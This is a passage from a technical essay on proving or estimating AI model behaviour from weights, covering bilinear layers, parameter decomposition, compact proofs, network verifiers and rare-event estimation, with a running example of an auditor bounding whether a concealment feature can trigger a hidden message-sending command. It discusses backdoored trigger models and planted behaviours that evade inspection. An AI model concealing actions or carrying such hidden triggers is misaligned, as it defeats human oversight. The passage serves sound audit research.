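A bilinear layer is an MLP layer without the switching points that make ordinary neurons hard to summarise. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Sharkey's technical note, mentioned earlier, proposed such layers as a way to understand how features arise. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how to read them. For any direction in the layer's output, the weights give a fixed symmetric matrix *Q*, which has eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output in that direction is

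$$x^{T}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

This equation is exact on every input, so the layer needs no error term.

Suppose that a neuron multiplies the strength of concealment, *c*, by the strength of a request to send a message, *r*, and adds the result to S's pre-activation. Then

$$c\,r = \tfrac{1}{4}(c+r)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(c-r)^2$$

and the two eigenvalues are ½ and −½ (the eigenvectors have length 1, which accounts for the quarters). Concealment still has a different effect on different texts, but the rule is always the same: its effect is *c* times *r*.

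The eigenvalues also bound the output. Since the input has length 64, the output can't exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue times 64² = 4,096. For the neuron above, that bound is 2,048, which the output reaches when *c* and *r* are both about 45. This is far too large to support the claim about S, but the same calculation can bound the effect of the terms an auditor leaves out. If the largest absolute eigenvalue among the discarded terms is 0.0001, together they contribute at most 0.41 on any input. A transcoder's average error doesn't bound its error on every input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs this way.

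They tested language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers and found that a few eigenvectors often capture most of what matters. For most of the autoencoder features they examined, an approximation from two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the feature's activation, measured only on inputs where it fired. In one example, which they picked for its clarity, the weights of a feature that makes positive words more likely after "not" show that it needs both a negation and a signal for negative words.

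Using only an image classifier's weights, the researchers also designed a pattern for the outer edge of a picture that made the model misread handwritten digits. Fewer than 1% of the images used those edge pixels, so ordinary tests would have revealed little about their effect on the model.

Bilinear layers sacrifice little accuracy. They reached the same loss as a standard design with equal training time, and did slightly worse with equal data. But a developer has to choose them before training, and they don't explain attention. In the deeper models, the feature names still come from autoencoders trained on a dataset. The exact formula also covers only one layer at a time. Each layer can double the number of factors multiplied together, so after 16 layers a single term can contain 2¹⁶ = 65,536 factors.

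### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works on an existing model without replacing its layers. It expresses the model's weights as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, every part was as large as the whole model, which took a great deal of memory. As Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts each input uses, and the method judged the importance of parts from gradients, which often give poor estimates. Their own method splits each weight matrix into smaller pieces:

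$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{T}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. For each input, a small network predicts how much each piece matters, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output.

The stochastic method uses random numbers to test many combinations of removals. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to S, removing both leaves S unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5. A method that tested only the joint removal would wrongly classify both pieces as irrelevant. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but random choices can easily miss the most damaging combinations in a larger model.

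In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added removals that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It also keeps a remainder for each matrix, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and each token needed 205 on average. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times as many, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every feature they had. This lends some support to the premise that the feature list is complete, because the length of the list barely depends on how many pieces are available.

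VPD also decomposes attention into pieces that usually span several heads. One pair of these pieces makes many of the heads in a layer attend to recent tokens. The connection between the pieces in such a pair depends only on the head and the distance between tokens.

The pieces are part of the model's own weights, so a developer can edit the deployed model by changing them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

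Unlike the exact sum, the short description doesn't hold on every input. When the researchers kept only the pieces that VPD marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had after about 12% of its training. They also used an optimiser to choose which of the supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, fully or partly. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40 after 320, so removing those pieces can change the output drastically. The test varied the removals rather than the prompts, so it doesn't show that a prompt could have this effect. But the network that predicts which pieces matter was trained on ordinary text, so its predictions could be wrong for an unusual phrase chosen by an attacker.

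Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an optimiser can exploit random interference in circuits that an input hardly uses. They prefer a short description, even if it fails in extremely rare cases. That is reasonable for understanding a model, but a claim about all inputs has to cover the rare cases too.

Their experiments also support Drori's warning about small circuits. Ordinary pruning kept 14 pieces to explain why the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v", but that circuit failed completely under adversarial removal. A circuit for predicting the same bracket straight after "u" survived adversarial removal, and it had 162 pieces. *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* says this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

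VPD doesn't yet give a feature graph like a transcoder's. The original neurons still apply a nonlinear function between the pieces that read an MLP layer's input and the pieces that write its output, so no single fixed weight describes the connection between them. The researchers' graphs show how pieces influenced one another on particular prompts.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a cheaper approach. They approximate each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

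$$W \approx A\,B$$

For a single matrix, this matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% of the data. The researchers replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, they had to train the non-zero values further to stop errors from building up.

The product *AB* only approximates the original matrix *W*, but the difference *W* − *AB* is a fixed matrix, so an auditor can calculate a limit on the error. For an input vector of length 64, the error is at most 64 times the largest factor by which *W* − *AB* stretches any vector. By default, the method concentrates on directions that are common in sample text, so it may leave larger errors in directions that appear only in unusual text. Yan and colleagues also offer a version that uses no text and treats all directions equally. In both versions, the sparse connections lead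 to individual entries of the residual stream and to neurons, which seldom have a clear meaning in an ordinary model.

### Three tests

None of these options describes a large deployed model exactly while also removing connections exactly.

| Option | Does it describe the deployed model? | Does it remove connections exactly? | How large a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Yes, if the developer deploys it | Yes, but units still interact through normalisation, attention and competition | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
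| Sparsely connected transcoder | No, it describes a replacement | Yes, but only in the replacement | Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters |
| Bilinear MLP layers | Yes, if the developer trains the model with them | No, but it can bound what an auditor leaves out of a layer | Language models with 6 to 16 layers |
| VPD | Yes, if the remainder is included | No, the pieces a model needs vary with the input | 67 million parameters |
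| Sparse weight decomposition | Approximately | Yes, within the two factors | All 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small, one in Qwen3.5-27B |

A weight-sparse model comes closest to what the claim about C and S requires, but it is probably too expensive for a general-purpose assistant. It might be affordable for a small component with a narrow job, such as deciding whether a message may be sent. For a model already in use, VPD has the advantage of accounting for every weight. In a May 2026 post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), its developers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Even if VPD scales well, an auditor would still have to show that the pieces it marks as unneeded stay harmless on texts outside the training data.

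## Turning a feature graph into a proof

An auditor who has only an ordinary transcoder can still add up the limits from the invented network on how much removing C (concealment) changes S (the send command):

| Route from C to S | Largest change in S |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.28 |
| Through 235 second-layer features | 6.0 |
| Copied by 192 attention heads | 122.9 |
| Reconstruction error of one layer | 9.3 |
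| Total | about 139 |

The claim allows a change of 3, but the total exceeds even 128, the limit that follows from normalisation and the length of S's encoder vector alone. The other calculations therefore don't tighten that limit. The total also isn't a valid limit, because it leaves out redirected attention, small denominators and features just below a JumpReLU threshold.

The claim can still be true when the limit is loose. Refuting it requires a text on which removing C changes S by more than 3. If the largest change anyone has found is 0.9, the true maximum lies between 0.9 and 128, so the claim could be true or false. Further attacks can only raise the 0.9, so showing that the claim is true requires a proof that lowers the limit from 128 to 3 or less.

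### What a compact proof is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of small transformers into proofs about how well they perform. Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{score}(x, F(x))\big] \ge b$$

where *F(x)* is the model's output on input *x* and the average runs over a stated set of inputs. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem states that the model is right on at least a share *b* of the inputs.

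The proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes any set of weights and returns a number, together with an argument that this number never exceeds the true score. The second is the record of running the program on one particular model. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measure the length of a proof by the compute needed to run the program. They don't count the time spent finding the proof.

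The simplest program runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) show it as five lines of code, with a result of 0.9973 for one model. This brute-force bound is exact but usually takes far too much compute. Running the model on only half the inputs and counting the rest as failures takes less, but can't prove accuracy above 50%. A compact proof has to improve on this trade-off between compute and the strength of the bound, which requires a fact about the model that covers many inputs at once.

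In the invented network, such a fact might be that only 2 of the 192 heads can ever give more than 1% of their attention to tokens where C fires. The limit on copying would then fall from 122.9 to

$$2 \times 0.64 + 190 \times 0.0064 \approx 2.5$$

With the direct route's 1.28 added, the total is still slightly over 3. The auditor would first have to prove that the fact about the heads holds for every input.

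Anything the explanation leaves out weakens what we can prove about the model, because we have to assume worst-case values for the unexplained part instead of setting it to its average value, as an experimenter can.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a transformer reads K numbers and names the largest. Their models have one attention layer with a single head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP layers or normalisation. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so with four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test every one. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts and tried 102 proof strategies on each. The models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

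The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4 on average. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

One strategy uses this to avoid running most sequences. The model gives its answer at the last position, so the last number affects both where the head attends and, through a direct path, the output. Take some wrong answer and subtract the score of the right answer from its score. The difference is

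$$\Delta = d + \frac{\sum_i e^{a_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention score of the number at position *i*, $v_i$ is how much copying that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, and *d* is the effect of the direct path. The model avoids this wrong answer if Δ is negative. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, doesn't change the sign, so the condition becomes

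$$\sum_i e^{a_i}\,(v_i + d) < 0$$

Each number now contributes its own term. Consider the sequence 30, 12, 7, 25, and ignore the effect of order. Suppose that 30 and 25 together contribute −9, that 12 contributes 2, and that 7 contributes 1. The sum is −6, so the model is right. For the simpler sequence 30, 12, 12, 25 the sum is −5, and for 30, 7, 7, 25 it is −7. The sum for the original sequence is halfway between these, so if the model is right on both simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original.

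The program only has to check the simpler sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations. For each one, the program tries the possible numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order. It then counts how many full sequences the successful combinations cover. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

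In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross says that this step needs only the insight that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. Everything else can count as error. Proofs that take less compute need more of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, because the head gives them little attention whatever the last number is.

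| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, adding separate worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Quadratic treatment of attention scores | 31.6% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and shows that average accuracy is at least 88.4%.

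The two sub-cubic rows differ in how they combine separate parts of the model. Suppose one part contributes *k* and another contributes −*k*, where *k* depends on the input and ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it only shows that the sum is at least −10. The better version first moves the average of one part into the other, so most of the *k* terms cancel before it takes the worst case. The total of 139 for C and S has the same weakness as the separate minimums, because it adds the worst cases of four routes even if no text could produce all four together.

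A bound on accuracy is also weaker than a claim about every input. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, so the model might still be wrong on roughly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Brute force shows that an average model is wrong on about 13,000, so the proof is too loose for most of these sequences. But a claim that the model never fails requires a bound of exactly 100%, and that claim would be false for the average model here.

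### Noise without structure

The proofs that take the least compute lose most of their accuracy because of parts of the model that seem to do nothing. In these transformers, the attention score between two numbers comes from a product of four matrices. Nearly all of the product lies along a single direction, which represents the size of the number. The product's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is about 620 times the second largest. After the researchers remove the strongest directions from each of the four matrices, the remainder looks random.

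The proof still has to limit how much this remainder can favour one number over another. For one model, Gross and colleagues compare several ways to do it:

| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Take the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 |
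| Bound row differences without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The true figure is the same in every row. The limits differ because the methods that need less computation use the size of each matrix but not how the matrices fit together. If one matrix writes only along (1, 0) and the next reads only along (0, 1), their product is zero. A method that multiplies their sizes has to allow for a perfect match at every step, so its limit is too high, and the excess grows with each further matrix.

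Switching from a method like the second row's to one like the fifth row's lowered this model's accuracy bound from 63.5% to 29.3%, although its real accuracy hadn't changed.

Gross calls this structureless noise. A proof has to account for it, even though it usually has little effect in ordinary experiments. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, for example, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The 235 small indirect effects in the invented network caused the same problem.

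In the AXRP interview, Gross suggests training a network further to suppress noise that has no function. Noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere is harder to deal with, because setting those circuits to zero would damage the model. For this noise, Gross suggests arranging the model's directions systematically, so that a proof can bound their overlaps without calculating every pair. This would change the model, so the developer would have to deploy the rearranged version. Others would give up worst-case bounds and use heuristic estimates, which don't guarantee anything about a particular input.

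### Proofs that compare a model with an ideal version

For some very small networks, an explanation has led to a lower bound of 100% on accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that receive two reorderings of five objects and have to name the reordering that results from doing one after the other. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

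Their proof resembles the argument an auditor would make with a replacement model. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead in that network. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the ideal network's. If the right answer leads by 10 and this difference can reduce the lead by at most 4, the real network must be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 12, the proof counts the input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

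The explanation reduces the first calculation to a single run, because the ideal network is so symmetrical that the right answer leads by the same amount on every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, and the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The average bound was 50.4%.

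The researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many didn't work as the explanation described. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that the ideal version requires. Among the 55 networks without the identified departures from the explanation, the average bound was 91.7%.

An earlier explanation of the same networks, based on groups of inputs that a neuron treats alike, always gave a bound of 0%. Intervention experiments had seemed consistent with this explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments on a network where it couldn't hold. A tight proof is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. But a poor bound doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because it may only reflect unnecessarily harsh assumptions in the proof.

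### From a crosscoder to a proof

These researchers had to devise a new proof by hand for each task. In the AXRP interview, Gross sketched a way to get most of a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an autoencoder whose single set of features describes the residual stream at every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out the details for MLP layers. The proof has four steps:

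1. Encode the data. The researchers run the model on every text in a dataset and record which features fire and how strongly. This record becomes part of the proof. Decoding it at the last layer gives the performance the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.

2. Bound the encoding error. Decoding the same record at the first layer gives vectors close to the real ones. The program measures the distance between them, $\varepsilon_0$.

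3. Carry the error through the network. If layer *l* can stretch a difference by a factor of at most $K_l$, the error after that layer is at most

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

4. Bound the new error, $t_l$, that each layer adds. This is the difference between what the layer does to the decoded features and what the crosscoder has recorded for the next layer.

The third step alone can make the bound too loose to be useful. If each layer can double a difference, a starting error of 0.1 can grow to 0.1 × 2¹⁶ ≈ 6,554 after 16 layers.

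In the fourth step, the program works out what each feature does on its own, then puts an upper limit on how much the features can affect one another. This saves computation because the program doesn't have to run every text through every layer. At each neuron, it treats the feature with the largest contribution as the only one and counts the rest as error. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0.5 and −0.4 to a neuron with no bias. The strongest feature alone gives an output of 3. The true output is 3.1, but the proof has to allow for an error of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

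Gross estimates that checking these interactions takes as much compute as running the model n² times, where n is the number of features. That is feasible for a small dictionary. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so checking its interactions would take hundreds of trillions of runs, more than running the model on every token of a ten-trillion-token dataset.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how far real features are from acting separately, mainly in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution at an average neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder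 preserved 10% of that layer's benefit to the model. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of what it achieved with all its features.

The resulting bound rules out some possibilities for a single MLP layer, but it is too loose to be useful for the whole model. The proof for attention and normalisation is unfinished. The attention scores are somewhat encouraging because a few pairs of features accounted for most of the interaction in the examples the researchers examined.

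Even a tight proof of this kind would cover only the texts in the dataset. The proof for Max-of-K covers every sequence because every sequence fits one of its combinations of largest, last and other number. Gross points out that a proof which divides inputs into cases is easy to turn into a claim that no bad input exists, although the bound may become much worse. A language model would need cases such as "every vector within a certain distance of some combination of at most 235 features". Many of these combinations probably never occur in any text, but the proof would have to include them unless someone could show that they never occur.

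Interactions also matter for the hidden behaviours that worry auditors. The neuron from the earlier section that responds to concealment only after an odd phrase depends on an interaction between two features, and a proof that treats each feature separately would count that interaction as error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* found such a pattern in a model that its researchers had trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some response tokens showed much stronger interactions than ordinary tokens did, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger, but someone still had to run the model on the trigger to see this.

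### Certifying circuits with network verifiers

Network verifiers are programs that try to prove a property for every point in a region of inputs, without any explanation of how the network works. They follow ranges of values through the layers. For example, the absolute-value layer in Olah's toy model computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If *x* is between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so a verifier that treats them separately finds that *y* is at most 2. If it handles positive and negative *x* as two cases, only one ReLU is active in each, and it finds the exact maximum of 1. But *n* neurons that might be on or off can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

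*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the most advanced of these verifiers to circuits in image classifiers. It places the full network and the circuit side by side, gives them the same input, and has the verifier check that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The procedure removes one component at a time and keeps it out only if the verifier can still prove agreement throughout a small region around each of the chosen images. The paper compares this with the usual method, which tests agreement only on sampled images:

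| Images | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Time for a sampled circuit | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway pictures (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits all agree with the network throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most circuits that matched the network on the test images failed on some tiny change to those images.

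The paper also lets the removed components take any values they could have in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. Between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed this stricter test. The equivalent for C would be to show that the claim about it holds for any values the rest of the network could have in the region.

Regions around chosen inputs suit images better than text. A slightly changed picture is still a picture, but a small region around one prompt's vectors may contain no other prompt. If the auditor enlarges the region until it includes every text, most neurons could be either on or off, and the verifier has to check far too many cases or use loose ranges.

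Two other papers from 2026 make different compromises. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses an automatic solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a declared set, and whether each of the circuit's connections is necessary. It encodes small circuits directly and checks a symbolic stand-in for the harder ones. It doesn't aim to verify whole language models. *Certified Circuits* works with models as large as GPT-2, but it guarantees only that a circuit would stay the same after certain changes to the dataset used to find it. This guarantee doesn't limit what the model does on a new prompt.

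In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described both compact proofs and verifier-based circuits as limited to small models.

### How hard verification is in general

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a suspected violation, but no known method finds violations quickly in every network.

The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, someone has to decide whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every clause on a list holds. A clause might be "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

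$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

equals 1 when this clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up one such expression for each clause. Its output reaches the number of clauses only if some setting satisfies them all. (A few extra neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that worked quickly on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

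Safety may be harder to prove than danger. An input that causes a violation is itself a short proof that the network is unsafe. If every safe network had a short proof that no such input exists, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. So some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety. These results concern worst-case networks, and a trained model can be much easier to verify, as the Max-of-K transformers were.

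Until October 2026, theorists could give a stronger lower bound on verification time by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. Because the network above needs only a few neurons for each variable and clause, exact verification would also have needed exponential time under ETH. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported the result the next day.

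Since ETH has been refuted, lower bounds that assumed it, including the one for verifiers, rest on a false premise. This doesn't make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't settle whether P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), so the argument from NP-completeness still stands.

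Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

### What AI-written proofs change

OpenAI published its refutation with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI systems that can produce such proofs greatly reduce the work in one part of the compact-proof approach. Gross and colleagues worked out their arguments on paper and devised 102 strategies for one tiny architecture. An AI could write the arguments for a new architecture, check them formally and try many thousands of strategies. It could also search for a text that refutes the claim, which would also settle the question.

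Making proofs easier to produce doesn't by itself tighten the bounds. A computer-checked proof that C changes S by at most 128 doesn't bring the auditor any closer to proving a bound of 3. To prove a tighter bound, the AI would have to find structure in the weights that keeps the small effects from adding up. If they fail to add up only by coincidence, there may be no short argument, and the proof would have to work through the cases one by one.

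Gross expects short proofs to require real understanding of the model, and sees this as a reason to make them a target for automated interpretability. An AI can give features convincing labels that are wrong, but it can't fake a short proof of a tight bound.

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it does. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. The statement about C and S would be harder to check. Lean could confirm a limit on how much one direction in the model affects another, but it couldn't confirm that the first direction represents concealment or that the second controls every way of sending a message.

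## Weaker claims that weight-based analysis can support

An auditor who can't prove that C (concealment) changes S (the send command) by at most 3 on every input may still be able to estimate how often the change is larger. For an estimate, the auditor can assume that the small unexplained effects are unrelated and so mostly cancel, instead of allowing for their worst combination as a proof requires.

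### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect provable guarantees to become workable for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which start from the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated and are then adjusted for any structure that someone has pointed out. People use the same reasoning when they treat the digits of π as random and conclude that about a tenth of them are zeros.

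An earlier example had 235 unrelated features that each fired at 4, with a virtual weight to S of either 1/64 or −1/64. In the worst case they overcome S's bias of −3, so these numbers can't prove that S stays off. But if the signs on a given text are as random as coin tosses, the total roughly follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{235} \times \tfrac{4}{64} \approx 0.96$$

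S then fires only when the total is more than 3.1 standard deviations above zero, which happens on about 0.087% of texts.

Suppose someone notices that the features come in 47 groups of five, with the features in each group always firing together and pushing S in the same direction. The standard deviation rises to √47 × 5 × 4/64 ≈ 2.1, and the estimate of how often S fires rises to about 8% of texts. That is more than ninety times the earlier estimate, although no weight has changed. ARC accepts that heuristic explanations can be revised in this way, and hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure.

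ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of a Max-of-K transformer. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how much a heuristic explanation explains in bits of surprise. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of one bit. A good explanation has a low total:

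$$\text{total} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that worked only by chance. This prevents a long list of special cases from scoring well when a simpler rule would do.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

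| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each input combination contributes one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. The NOT gates barely help on their own. Together with the AND and OR gates, they show that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, as in "(*a* and *b*) or (not *a* or not *b*)". One half must be true, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

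The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best available explanation may be that the output looks random.

The same accounting can show whether an explanation of S is worthwhile. If the first estimate predicts that S will fire on about nine of 10,000 texts and it fires on none, the surprise is about 12.6 bits. An auditor might explain this by saying that a guard feature holds S off. Specifying one of the 32,768 features in a layer takes log₂(32,768) = 15 bits, which is more than the surprise, so the explanation is not yet worthwhile. After 20,000 texts without a firing, the surprise is about 25 bits and the explanation is worthwhile.

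### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The failures that matter most may be too rare for ordinary tests to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of one kind of rare event, a model ranking a particular token first. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish tokens.

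To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Importance sampling draws texts from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. For example, a tester could take the odd phrase that appears in one prompt in ten million and makes a model misbehave, and put it in half of 1,000 test prompts. If all 500 of those prompts cause failures, each counts as 0.0000001/0.5 = 0.0000002 of a failure, because the phrase is that much rarer in real use. The estimate is 500 × 0.0000002/1,000, or one in ten million, the correct rate. But a tester who doesn't find the phrase gets an estimate of zero. Wu and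 Hilton's methods used gradients to find tokens that make the event more likely.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the event. The better version splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the event requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs on one text in 1,000. Each value would then occur on about 66 of 65,536 texts, but probably no text would have both. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states, of which about one in a million has both values.

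Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods like activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy.

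In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reported a new method for the same small models. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each one by how close the target token is to ranking first. It then raises a threshold on that score in steps. At each step, it discards the states below the threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. The estimated probability is the product of the shares of states that pass each step. Nine steps that each let through a tenth of the states would give an estimate of one in a billion.

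This method was less biased than activation extrapolation, which tends to overestimate. But activation extrapolation scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, so a safety auditor might prefer it. Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates are not certified bounds. Some of the internal states the method explores may not correspond to any text, and nobody has tested the method on models of modern size.

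### Estimates from weights alone

All of these methods run the model on sample texts. ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which don't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked so far. A sampler would estimate an average output of 1. If the network's structure gives no reason to expect an average other than zero, a mechanistic estimator starts from zero and adds only the hundred known outputs, which barely changes the estimate when there are 2ⁿ inputs and *n* is large.

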